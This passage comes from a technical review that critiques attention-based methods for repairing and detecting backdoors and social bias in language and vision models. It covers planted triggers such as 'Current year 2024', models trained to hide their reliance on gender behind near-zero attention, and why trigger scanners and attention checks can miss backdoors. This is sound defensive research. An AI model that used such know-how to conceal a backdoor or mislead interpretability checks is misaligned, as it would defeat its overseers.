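ATLAS starts with the top-ranked layer and lowers $\lambda$ step by step until the bias ratio stops improving. It then does the same in two more layers, and repeats the search for every prompt. For the cab prompt, the search on GPT-J chose a factor of 0.01 in layer 19 and 0.6 in layer 21. AtPatch scales up the remaining columns, but the ATLAS formula doesn't change the other weights, so the row sums to less than 1. The last token therefore receives less information about the grandfather without receiving more about anything else.

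To average over prompts, Adiga and colleagues convert the bias ratios into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{EBS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,1-b_i} .$$

A ratio of 1 contributes 1 to the average, a ratio of 2 contributes 0.37, and a ratio of 3 contributes 0.14, so higher scores mean less bias. The table shows scores before and after the edit for two BBQ categories and for WinoGender, where the model chooses between "he" and "she" in sentences about people such as doctors. The last column shows the average gain over these and ten other sets of questions.

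| Model | Age | Race/ethnicity | WinoGender | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 0.309 → 0.746 | 0.423 → 0.740 | 0.370 → 0.969 | 0.313 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.240 → 0.475 | 0.360 → 0.625 | 0.068 → 0.153 | 0.190 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.486 → 0.579 | 0.548 → 0.832 | 0.728 → 0.815 | 0.173 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.399 → 0.514 | 0.527 → 0.629 | 0.255 → 0.409 | 0.127 |

The four average gains have a mean of about 0.20, lower than the 0.28 in the paper's abstract. The researchers checked fluency on GPT-J and found little loss. Perplexity rose by an average of 0.34%, for example from 9.10 to 9.15 on the questions about age. Perplexity measures how naturally the text reads, so it does not show whether the edited model can still pick the right person when the prompt does contain the answer.

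Some of the improvement in the bias score comes from how $\lambda$ is chosen, because the search picks the value that brings the ratio closest to 1 and the score measures how close the ratio is to 1 on the same prompt. Running the same search on other layers of GPT-J is more informative. Editing three random, middle-ranked or bottom-ranked layers reduced the ratio less than editing the top three, so attention to the candidates in those three later layers does influence which one the model picks.

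The edited model still chooses one of the two candidates. In GPT-J, the edit switched the top answer to the other candidate in 26% of the questions about religion and 83% of those combining race with socioeconomic status. A user who sees only the top answer would often get the opposite of the original model's guess, made with less confidence.

The bias ratio also counts any preference as bias, whether or not it reflects a stereotype. A model that always favoured the first person mentioned would score badly even if the protected attribute had no effect on its choice. Adiga and colleagues checked the effect of order by swapping the two candidates, and the scores barely changed (0.309 and 0.295 for age in the unedited GPT-J). But a model that always favoured the first person would also get the same score in both orders, so the check cannot rule out such a preference.

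### Is concentrated attention less fair?

ATLAS lowers attention to one chosen answer. A different idea is that biased models concentrate too much on a few stereotyped words, so that spreading attention more evenly should make them fairer. Attanasio and colleagues proposed this in 2022 and trained models to keep their attention spread out. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Attend More or Less?*, challenged the idea with a method that changes how concentrated attention is after training. They multiply every attention score by one number, $\beta$, before the softmax:

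$$A_{ij}(\beta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l}\exp(\beta\, q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})} .$$

With $\beta = 1$ the model is unchanged. A smaller $\beta$ brings the weights closer together, until at $\beta = 0$ every token gets the same weight. A larger $\beta$ widens the differences, so the highest-scoring token takes more and more of the row. The scores from the worked row for "film" (2 for "brilliant", 1 for "film" and for the separator, 0 for "a") give these weights:

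| Token's score | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 1 (two tokens, each) | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

One of these tokens could be the word "women" in a tweet that a classifier has to label as sexist or not. If "women" has the top score, halving $\beta$ lowers its weight from 0.53 to 0.39. If an insult has the top score and "women" has the lowest, halving $\beta$ doubles the weight on "women" from 0.07 to 0.14, and doubling $\beta$ nearly removes it. Zayed and colleagues give this as the reason neither raising nor lowering $\beta$ is always fairer. Broader attention helps when the model concentrates on stereotyped words, but it adds weight to those words when the model is focused elsewhere.

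They tested this on BERT and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, with one dataset for detecting sexism (Twitter) and two for detecting toxic comments (Wikipedia and Jigsaw). Their main fairness measure compares the model's positive rate before and after swapping the gender words in a set of template sentences:

$$\text{DP} = 1 - \left|P(\hat Y=1 \mid \text{swapped}) - P(\hat Y=1 \mid \text{original})\right| .$$

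DP resembles flip rate, but opposite flips cancel out. If the swap turns 10% of the sentences from toxic to harmless and another 10% from harmless to toxic, DP is a perfect 1 while the flip rate is 20%.

For each model and dataset, the researchers tried values of $\beta$ from 0 to 10 and kept the fairest one that reduced performance on validation data by less than 3%. The table lists the chosen $\beta$ and the percentage change in DP, with the standard deviation over five training runs.

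| Dataset | BERT: β | BERT: change in DP | RoBERTa: β | RoBERTa: change in DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.5 | +1.87 ± 0.86 | 4 | +0.94 ± 0.68 |
| Wikipedia | 0.3 | +2.72 ± 0.73 | 9 | +2.32 ± 0.77 |
| Jigsaw | 0.4 | +2.28 ± 0.17 | 0.5 | +0.60 ± 0.64 |

BERT did best with broader attention on all three datasets, while RoBERTa did best with much narrower attention on two of them. The method of Attanasio and colleagues, which always broadens attention, lowered the fairness score in five of the six cases, although in three of these the drop was smaller than the variation between runs. The gains in the table are also modest, and the smallest is within that variation. The limit on lost performance matters because fairness kept rising as $\beta$ approached 0, while performance fell. This is expected, since a classifier that cannot recognise sexist tweets can hardly treat men and women differently.

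These results don't show how much attention the gender words received, because Zayed and colleagues did not measure the weights on those words and applied one value of $\beta$ to every token in every layer. In BERT, the tokens with the highest weights are often separators, so broadening attention probably moves weight from them to ordinary words, including gender words. If so, BERT may have become fairer while attending more to gender, the opposite of what we would expect if too much attention to gender caused the bias.

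### Bias through proxies

In the earlier lending example, the model disadvantaged women through occupation. A feature that stands in for a protected attribute is called a proxy. *Attributing Fair Decisions with Attention Interventions* (Mehrabi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to find proxies without assuming that the protected attribute causes the unfairness.

Their model is simpler than a transformer. It has a single attention layer that gives each feature $k$ of a record one weight, $\alpha_k$, and adds up the features' vectors $e_k$ in those proportions:

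$$\alpha = \text{softmax}\big(w^{\top}\tanh(E)\big), \qquad r = \tanh\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k e_k\Big).$$

$E$ holds the vectors of all the features, and $w$ is a vector learned in training. Two ordinary layers then turn $r$ into a decision. The attention layer has no residual path around it, so setting a feature's weight to zero removes that feature's information completely. In a transformer, the information would still travel along the feature's own residual path.

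The procedure has three steps:

1. Record the model's statistical parity difference, which is the largest gap between any two groups in the share of positive decisions.
2. Set one feature's weight to zero in every record, measure the gap again, and restore the weight. Repeat this for each feature. If removing a feature narrows the gap or leaves it unchanged, mark the feature as unfair.
3. Multiply the weights of all marked features by a decay rate between 0 and 1, and use the new weights for the final decisions.

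Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, a gap of 20 points. The gap is 18 points without the gender field, 6 without occupation, and 24 without savings. The procedure marks gender and occupation, because removing either one narrows the gap, and leaves savings unmarked. A decay rate of 0.5 halves the attention weights of the marked features, and a rate of 0 removes those features. The choice of features doesn't depend on their original weights, so the procedure can mark a feature that gets little attention and skip one that gets a lot.

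Mehrabi and colleagues tested it first on artificial data with a built-in proxy. The proxy is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the protected attribute matches it 90% of the time. The true outcome is positive for 70% of people whose proxy is 1 and 30% of people whose proxy is 0. Once the proxy is known, the protected attribute doesn't help predict the outcome, so a model that uses only the proxy reaches the highest possible accuracy, 70%. Its flip rate is zero, yet it gives a positive decision to 90% of one group and 10% of the other, a gap of 80 percentage points.

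In the experiment, removing the proxy sharply reduced both the gap and the accuracy, while removing the protected attribute changed little. A second artificial dataset had no such proxy, and 90% of the people in it shared one value of the protected attribute. There, removing the protected attribute narrowed the gap. Which feature carries the bias therefore depends on the data. A method that checks only the protected attribute's column would have missed the larger problem in the dataset with the proxy.

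Results were similar on real data. In the UCI Adult census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, relationship and marital status both made the model less fair. The relationship field can be "husband" or "wife", so it often reveals a person's gender. Weng and colleagues' lowest flip rate, 4.53%, was for gender in census data. If their model also relied on relationship or marital status, that rate would understate how differently it treated men and women.

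Removing every marked feature from the Adult model left a gap of only 1.2 percentage points and an accuracy of 77%. But about three quarters of the people in this dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a model that predicted "no" for everyone would be almost as accurate and have no gap. Lowering the weights only partway gives less drastic compromises between fairness and accuracy.

Mehrabi and colleagues also used the same kind of model to tell nurses' biographies from dentists'. They knew which words revealed gender, so they skipped the search and lowered the attention to those words directly. The table shows the gap between men and women in the share of actual nurses, or actual dentists, that the model recognised.

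| Model | Gap for nurses | Gap for dentists | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.1 points | 4.7 points | 95.8% |
| Trained with gender words masked | 6.2 points | 3.8 points | 94.6% |
| Attention to gender words lowered after training | 2.5 points | 2.0 points | 95.1% |

This is the clearest case of attention to a protected attribute contributing to unfair decisions. The researchers also marked the three words with the highest attention weights in a few example biographies. In the original model these were mostly gendered words, whereas the corrected model gave high weights to terms such as "R.N.", for registered nurse. A few examples cannot show how common this pattern is, and it is much easier to find in a single attention layer with no residual path than in a transformer. Still, the test shows that such a model can weight gender words heavily when they help predict the label.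 The gap of 6.2 points that remained after training without gender words suggests that the rest of the text still contained clues to gender.

Photographs contain only proxies for protected attributes such as gender. *Fairness-aware Vision Transformer via Debiased Self-Attention* (Qiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a vision transformer trained to predict hair colour. Its attention heat map highlighted red lips and eye shadow, which correlated with hair colour in the training photographs. The paper's remedy, Debiased Self-Attention, is applied during training. It first finds such patches by training a helper model to predict gender well and hair colour badly, so that the helper relies on patches that reveal gender. It then alters the patches the helper relies on most and trains the final model on the original and altered photographs together, with a penalty that keeps the attention weights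 for the two versions similar.

Qiang and colleagues report smaller gaps between groups at competitive accuracy, and less attention to the misleading features. Retraining takes more compute than editing a finished model's weights, but it lets the model learn to rely on the hair instead. An edit can only redistribute attention among features the model has already learned to use.

Free text has the same difficulty, since a reader can infer race or ethnicity from a passage that never states it. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026), a study of how language models represent race and ethnicity, found that the information was spread over many features connected with geography, language, culture and history. Adjusting a small set of neurons did not fully control the biased behaviour. Correcting a single word's attention column is unlikely to do better when the cues are scattered across the text.

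### Why a protected attribute is not a trigger

A repair can remove a backdoor trigger's influence completely without losing anything useful, because the trigger is irrelevant to the task. Putting the word "Entirely" in front of a film review, for example, doesn't change the review's correct label. A protected attribute, however, can be relevant. In the sentence "Anna told Paul that she was late", a model that ignored gender would be less able to tell that "she" refers to Anna.

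Excess attention is harder to identify in medicine. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) found that language models predicted patients' risks better overall when the prompt included demographic details. The improvement could reflect real differences in risk between populations, or stereotypes learned in pre-training. To separate the two, the researchers gave the models only a patient's race, ethnicity or gender, with no clinical evidence. One model's explanations about diabetes were contradictory, with one stating that white people have a higher rate than other groups and another that Black and Hispanic people do. The researchers concluded that the improvement may come from unstable shortcuts and should be treated with caution. A large attention weight on "Hispanic" would look the same whether the model was using a real risk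 factor or a shortcut.

Bias also does not have to show up in attention. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) looked for demographic bias in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately after attention, and left the role of attention to later work. Other researchers score whole attention heads by how strongly they respond to a change of gender. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026), for instance, ranks heads by how much a small change in their attention weights would affect the model's error on pairs of sentences that differ in gender. A head can rank high even if its attention weights are ordinary.

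Comparison with a clean model is also harder for social bias. Lyu and colleagues could train clean baseline models by leaving out the poisoned reviews, but social bias comes from the ordinary training data, so there is no such clean version. A lender could randomly reassign the gender field in its past records and train a second model on them. The reassigned field would not help that model predict outcomes, so its attention to that field could serve as a baseline. But the model could still learn from occupation and would reproduce any bias that comes through it.

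## Does excess attention cause the wrong output?

Weng and colleagues' definition of over-attention includes a causal claim, that large attention weights distort the output and so produce the wrong prediction. This combines two claims that need separate evidence. The route claim is that information about the trigger reaches the output through attention. The excess claim is that the attack works because the weight on the trigger is unusually large, and would fail if the weight were normal. A tool that lowers unusually large columns of attention weights to normal levels works only if the excess claim is true.

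### Setting a column to zero

Weng and colleagues support their definition with a small preliminary test. They trained a vision transformer on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and planted a backdoor with BadNets, a standard attack that adds a fixed pattern to some of the training images. They then took 100 triggered images that the model had misclassified as the attacker wanted and set one token's attention column to zero at a time. Only 3 attacks still succeeded when they zeroed the trigger's column, compared with an average of 99.3 when they zeroed another token's column. The trigger columns had an average weight of 0.71. The researchers concluded that over-attention "largely determined the model's anomalous behavior".

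The test supports the route claim but provides almost no evidence about the excess claim. Only attention moves information between tokens, so zeroing the trigger's column in every head and layer stops all other tokens from receiving information from it. This is much like covering the patch with a blank square. The attack was almost bound to fail, because a backdoored model behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

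Zeroing the trigger patch would have made the backdoor attack fail even if the trigger's attention weight had been 0.05. In a digit classifier without a backdoor, zeroing the one patch that distinguishes a 4 from a 9 might also change the answer, but that wouldn't show that the model had attended to the patch too much.

The comparison with other tokens doesn't help answer the question either. Each row sums to 1, so if one column averages 0.71, all the others share 0.29. In an image with 50 tokens, they would average about 0.006 each, and zeroing one would remove less than a hundredth as much weight as zeroing the trigger's column. A fairer control would remove a similar amount of weight from harmless patches, for example in images where attention is concentrated on a single stroke of the digit.

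Weng and colleagues also don't specify which layers and heads they edited, or whether they scaled up the rest of each row afterwards. Without rescaling, a row that gave the trigger 0.71 would sum to only 0.29, so the test would also have shrunk everything else the token received. They counted only whether the model still chose the attacker's digit, so a model that gave a different wrong digit would have counted as repaired.

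### Lowering the weight by degrees

To test the excess claim, we would have to lower the trigger's weight without hiding the trigger. One way is to subtract a number $\delta$ from its attention score before the softmax. If token $i$ originally gives the trigger $t$ a weight of $A_{it}$, the new weight is

$$A_{it}(\delta) = \frac{A_{it}\,e^{-\delta}}{1 - A_{it} + A_{it}\,e^{-\delta}} .$$

The row still sums to 1, and the other tokens keep their proportions. The trigger's value vector doesn't change.

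The table applies this to two invented models that both give the trigger a weight of 0.71. The trigger's value vector pushes the output towards the attacker's digit with a strength of 1 in model A and 20 in model B. Suppose that the attack succeeds whenever weight times strength exceeds 0.5, and that a harmless patch in the same place would get a weight of 0.04.

| δ | Trigger's weight | Push in model A | Push in model B |
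|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 14.2 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Column set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing the trigger's attention column stops the attack in both models, so Weng and colleagues' test could not distinguish them. Reducing the weight to its normal value of 0.04 stops the attack only in model A, so excess attention causes the wrong output there. Model B also attends to the trigger far more than normal, but its attack works without the extra weight.

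The experiment should record the probability of the attacker's digit at each step, as well as whether the prediction changes. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), a study of tests that switch off one attention head at a time, shows that when a model is near its maximum score, an edit can make it much less confident without changing its answer. Weng and colleagues started from 100 successes out of 100, so the 99.3 is consistent with many such drops in confidence. The 2026 paper also requires matched controls, evaluated on data not used to choose the head.

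A second experiment could do the reverse and force a clean model to give the trigger patch a weight of 0.71. The model would lose much of its information about the digit and might well make mistakes, but we would not expect these to favor the attacker's digit, because nothing in its training linked the patch to that answer. Comparing its errors with the backdoored model's would separate the harm done by attending too little to the digit from the harm done by the trigger's content.

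Existing experiments come close to the graded test but don't match it. When Lyu and colleagues removed the drifting heads from BERT, they removed everything those heads carried, not only the excess attention. AtPatch's repair is closer because it lowers a flagged column to its average on clean data. But if the trigger is in an empty corner of the image, that average may be so low that the repair is almost the same as setting the column to zero.

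Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, kept the trigger visible but flattened the attention in one head at a time, so that every token gave equal weight to itself and to each earlier token. They used a backdoored version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, with the trigger phrase "Current year 2024". In the layers most important to the backdoor, flattening a single head reduced the attack success rate by 40% on average (range 39.8% to 43.2%).

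So the backdoor depends on where those heads attend, which goes beyond the route claim. But flattening changes the weight on every token, and it can raise or lower the trigger's. If the trigger takes up 4 of 40 tokens, the last token gives it 10% of its attention after flattening. That would be a large cut for a head that had concentrated on the trigger, but an increase for one that had given it almost no attention, as in Microsoft's double triangle. The drop in attack success doesn't show whether attention to the trigger rose or fell.

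Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised attention in graded steps, though in normal language models. They added up to 2 to the attention scores of all articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, in every layer and head. At the highest setting, average attention to these tokens, measured five tokens back, rose by 16% to 24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or the smaller of two Llama models. They may have worsened in the larger Llama model, but the researchers tested it with only two random seeds. In OPT-1.3B, the fourth model, gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

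The tokens still mattered, since replacing prepositions in OPT-1.3B usually harmed predictions more than replacing the same number of content words. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens contribute through what their vectors contain, not through how much attention they receive. Their result shows that a token can matter even when extra attention to it has no effect. But they raised attention by only 24%, whereas a trigger in Lyu's BERT classifiers received three times its normal weight on average. Dangal and Shakya also did not check that the added attention reached the longer distances at which they measured most of the predictions.

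### Is attention an explanation?

The claim that excess attention causes the wrong output is part of an older dispute about whether a large attention weight explains a model's answer. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that it usually does not. They studied text classifiers and question-answering models built on LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text word by word and carries information forward. In these models, a single attention layer on top of the LSTM gives each word one weight, and the weighted sum of the words' vectors determines the answer.

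They first checked whether words with large attention weights were also important by two other measures. These were the gradient, which is how sensitive the answer is to a small change in the word's input, and how much the answer changed when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of words and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. On IMDB film reviews, attention had an average $\tau$ of 0.37 with the gradient measure and about 0.30 with deletion. On posts about hockey and baseball, both averages were below 0.15.

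Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the model alone. In one negative review, the model put much of its weight on "waste". They found that a very different set of weights, which emphasized words such as "was", gave the same answer. Even shuffling the weights at random changed the output for this review by a median of only 0.006. If emphasizing "was" gives the same answer as emphasizing "waste", they argued, we cannot say that the model called the review negative because it attended to "waste".

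Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the swapped weights, because Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each review and no trained model had produced them. An average IMDB review has 179 words and the model predicts only one number, so many combinations of weights will give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can offer one explanation even if others are possible.

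"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed first checking whether a task needs attention at all. On news articles, giving every word equal attention weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the learned weights cannot explain much of the model's output on that task. The score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706, on hospital records, where the task was to identify patients with diabetes.

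Next they tested whether the attention weights were useful outside the model that produced them. They gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation, and compared its results with those from equal weights, weights the simple network learned itself, and weights from an "adversary". The adversary was a model trained to give nearly the same answers as the original with attention as different as possible. The table shows F1 scores.

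| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST film reviews | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights did better than the adversary's on three of the four tasks, so they contain information about which words matter. But on the anemia task, the adversary's weights did just as well, although they came from a model designed to attend differently.

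Whether attention weights can be swapped without changing the output also seems to depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) extended the adversary method to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, where it failed to produce clearly different weights. Most of the backdoored and biased models discussed so far are classifiers, the kind of model in which researchers have found alternative weights most easily.

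Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to artificial weights matters less for over-attention than for explanation, because a repair tool also imposes weights that the model did not produce, and we need to know what happens when it does. The LSTM architecture is a harder problem. By the time an LSTM reaches its attention layer, the vector for "was" already contains information about "waste", so moving weight between them may change little. Jain and Wallace's results are consistent with this. The correlation between attention and the gradient measure on IMDB rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 when they used a simpler model that doesn't mix words before attention.

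In a transformer's first layer, each vector represents only its own token. By later layers, attention has already mixed information between tokens, so editing the trigger's column of the attention matrix may come too late to stop information that has moved to other positions.

### Weight times value

As the earlier separator example showed, a token with a large weight adds little if its value vector is small. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the vector that token $j$ actually adds to token $i$:

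$$\lVert A_{ij}\, W_O v_j \rVert = A_{ij}\,\lVert W_O v_j\rVert ,$$

where $W_O$ is the part of the output matrix that belongs to the head.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT, using the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues studied. In the head with the greatest relative variation, the longest transformed value vector was about 13 times the length of the shortest. For separator tokens, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heavier weights tended to fall on shorter vectors, which cancelled much of the separators' apparent importance. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, so a large weight on a word like "Entirely" does not by itself suggest a short vector.

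Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although both received about the same attention. A rare word chosen as a trigger may therefore have more influence than a common word with the same attention weight, even before any poisoning.

The column-zeroing test therefore has a more modest use, which is to check whether attention to the trigger affects the output at all. A trigger with an attention weight of 0.71 could in principle be a harmless attention sink, with a value vector close to zero. Zeroing the trigger's column stopped 97 of 100 attacks, so in this model attention to the trigger evidently did affect the output.

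Length is not the whole answer, because direction matters too. In the earlier example in which the second number encodes praise, the values (3, 0) and (0, −3) have the same length, but only (0, −3) turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one. If $u$ is the direction that separates the attacker's answer from the correct one, a better measure of the trigger's direct effect is

$$A_{it}\; u^{\top} W_O v_t .$$

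Comparing this measure between clean and backdoored models would show whether poisoning mainly raises the attention weight $A_{it}$, mainly changes the value $v_t$, or does both. Lyu's averages and the 0.71 in Weng and colleagues' test cover only the weight. The proposed measure would still leave out effects that pass through other tokens or later layers.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Dangal and Shakya still describe the question as contested. Researchers have recently mostly moved from asking whether attention is an explanation in general to comparing attention weights with the effects of changing the input or the model. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) takes the sceptical view that observing attention weights without intervening cannot establish a cause.

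The best recent evidence that attention weights reflect influence on the output comes from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025). Its method removes parts of the input, observes how the output changes, and learns to combine the weights from different heads to predict those changes. It predicts them about as well as methods that need far more computation. Attention weights can therefore indicate influence, but only once experiments have shown how much to count each head's weights. The height of a column in one head, or in a plain average over heads, has not been calibrated in this way.

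Evidence from translation models supports the same conclusion. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, examined 50 linguistic phenomena in four models. They found that the average attention a head gave to a relation between words did not necessarily match how much that attention helped the translation. The researchers suggest that several heads learn overlapping functions. If a backdoor is similarly redundant, it could survive a correction to the head that attends most conspicuously to the trigger.

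*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of methods for tracing an output back to its inputs, names two standard alternatives to reading a single attention map. Attention rollout averages each layer's map with the residual path, then multiplies the maps together to follow information across layers, but it still ignores the value vectors. Relevance propagation starts from the predicted class's score and distributes it backwards through the attention and feed-forward layers, keeping the total constant at each layer.

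### Reliance without visible attention

Low attention can be as misleading as high attention. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed that a model can give gendered words almost no visible attention and still rely on them. In one task, the model decided from a short biography whether a person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. The researchers had removed most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons from the data, so gender was a useful clue. In another task, the model identified a person's gender from a biography, and the researchers had assigned the labels from the pronouns alone.

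The table compares an ordinary BERT, a BERT with deliberately low attention to gendered words, and a BERT whose input never included those words. Attention here means the share of the classification token's attention weight that goes to gendered words, averaged over heads.

| Model | Surgeon or physician: accuracy | Attention to gendered words | Gender identification: accuracy | Attention to gendered words |
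|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.2% | 13.9% | 100% | 80.8% |
| Low attention | 97.2% | below 0.001% | 99.9% | below 0.001% |
| No gendered words | 95.0% | – | 72.8% | – |

The low-attention model could hardly have identified gender with 99.9% accuracy without using the pronouns, because the model that was never given them reached only 72.8%. Checking each head separately would not have revealed this reliance either. In another version, even the head that attended most to gendered words gave them a weight below 0.001%. Concealment did make some smaller models less accurate on a sentiment task when their attention to the relevant words fell.

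Pruthi and colleagues then set the remaining attention to gendered words to zero, much as Weng and colleagues later did with triggers. An LSTM model still identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time, because it had passed the information to neighbouring words before the attention layer. In a model that didn't mix information between words before attention, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance level. That model had compensated for the tiny attention weights by giving gendered words much longer vectors. Pruthi and colleagues demonstrated these two mechanisms only in the simpler models, not in BERT.

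The low attention weights also misled people. Three graduate students read biographies with the most attended words highlighted and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They answered yes for 66% of the predictions from an ordinary LSTM model and 0% of those from the low-attention version, which was about as accurate and also relied on gender. They still rated the low-attention version's highlighted words 2.67 out of 4 as a guide to what drove its predictions, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary model.

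Low attention to a protected attribute therefore does not prove that a model is fair. Pruthi and colleagues deliberately made their models conceal their reliance on the attribute, and their results don't show how often this happens by accident. But even when nobody intends to hide anything, a transformer's first layers can copy gender from "she" into the words around it, and later layers can then use it while giving "she" very little weight. Measuring the flip rate could still expose the bias, since that test doesn't depend on the attention map.

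## How is abnormal attention detected?

Detecting a backdoor can mean determining whether a downloaded model has one, whether a particular input to a model already in use carries a trigger, or which words or image patches caused a suspicious output.

All three are harder than the measurements in BERT and Llama, where the researchers had planted the triggers themselves. A backdoored model's attention maps look normal until the trigger is in the input, so a detector first has to find a candidate trigger to insert. With bias, the protected attribute is known from the start, and the hard part is finding the other words that reveal it.

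### AttenTD: trying thousands of words

Lyu and colleagues built AttenTD to decide whether a sentiment classifier has a backdoor. It starts from 5,486 neutral words and a fixed set of 80 IMDB reviews, half positive and half negative, each cut to 16 tokens. It inserts every word into the reviews in turn, which takes about 440,000 runs of the classifier. A word that reverses the label of 90% of the reviews becomes a candidate trigger. (A trigger that forces one label can reverse at most half of a balanced set, so the 90% presumably applies to one class at a time.)

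Some triggers are phrases, and 5,486 words form 30 million ordered pairs and 165 billion triples, far too many to try. AttenTD therefore gives each word a score,

$$p_{\text{troj}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p^{\,i}_{\text{true}} ,$$

where $p^{\,i}_{\text{true}}$ is the probability of the positive class for review $i$ with the word inserted. It then builds phrases from the five highest-scoring words only. Even with repeats, that gives 25 pairs and 125 triples. The shortcut relies on part of a phrase trigger shifting the output when inserted alone.

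In its last stage, AttenTD inserts each candidate into the clean reviews and checks whether any heads drift to it. It uses the same rule as for attention focus drifting, but with looser thresholds. A head drifts if more than 40% of the tokens attend most to the candidate in more than 15 reviews. For classifiers trained on SST-2, the thresholds are 15% and 4 reviews. If a candidate makes heads drift, AttenTD labels the model as backdoored.

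| Detector | IMDB | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttenTD | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| ULP | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Jacobian | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| T-Miner | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

These are accuracies on test sets in which about half of the models were backdoored, so guessing would score about 0.5. The competing detectors were weak baselines because Neural Cleanse, ULP and Jacobian were designed for image classifiers, which take continuous inputs, and T-Miner was not designed for transformers.

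It is also unclear how much of AttenTD's accuracy comes from attention. A neutral word that reverses 90% of labels is strong evidence of a backdoor even without attention maps, and Lyu and colleagues don't report how well this label filter does alone. Their figures suggest that it accounts for much of the accuracy. Among clean SST-2 models, 28% had a non-semantic head that drifted to an inserted word, even under stricter thresholds. Yet AttenTD's accuracy was 0.95 on 200 models, 100 of them clean, so it can have wrongly flagged at most about 10% of the clean ones. The label filter must have removed many candidates that the attention check would have accepted.

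The tests covered only sentiment classifiers with short triggers. Most of these triggers came from a lexicon of neutral words, as did AttenTD's search list, so the list probably often contained the actual trigger. A trigger that was a made-up string or a whole sentence would be a harder test.

### Microsoft's scanner: getting the model to leak its trigger

AttenTD's search doesn't work on a large language model, which has no label to reverse and a much larger vocabulary. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues' four-step scanner narrows the search by extracting candidate triggers from the model's own output.

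Chat models are trained on conversations in which special markers open and close each turn. The scanner tries to make the model leak its trigger by giving it only the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model continues with text resembling the requests in its fine-tuning data, and in a backdoored model this text often contains the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings. In the "I HATE YOU" task, 54% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model. For insecure code, the range was 42% to 51%.

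Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute this to memorisation of the poisoned data. However, half of the training requests in both tasks began with the trigger, so a model that merely imitated those requests would also begin with it about half the time. Sampling settings that favour likely tokens could raise that share. They also found that leaked outputs matched poisoned training examples more closely than clean ones, but every poisoned example in that test ended in the same repeated sentence, which makes a close match easier.

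Poisoning half of the data is realistic for an attacker who trains a model and uploads it, but much less so for one who plants documents on the web and hopes that a developer collects them. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite evidence that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples is enough to backdoor even large models. If so, the trigger could appear in a tiny share of the training text and might never leak.

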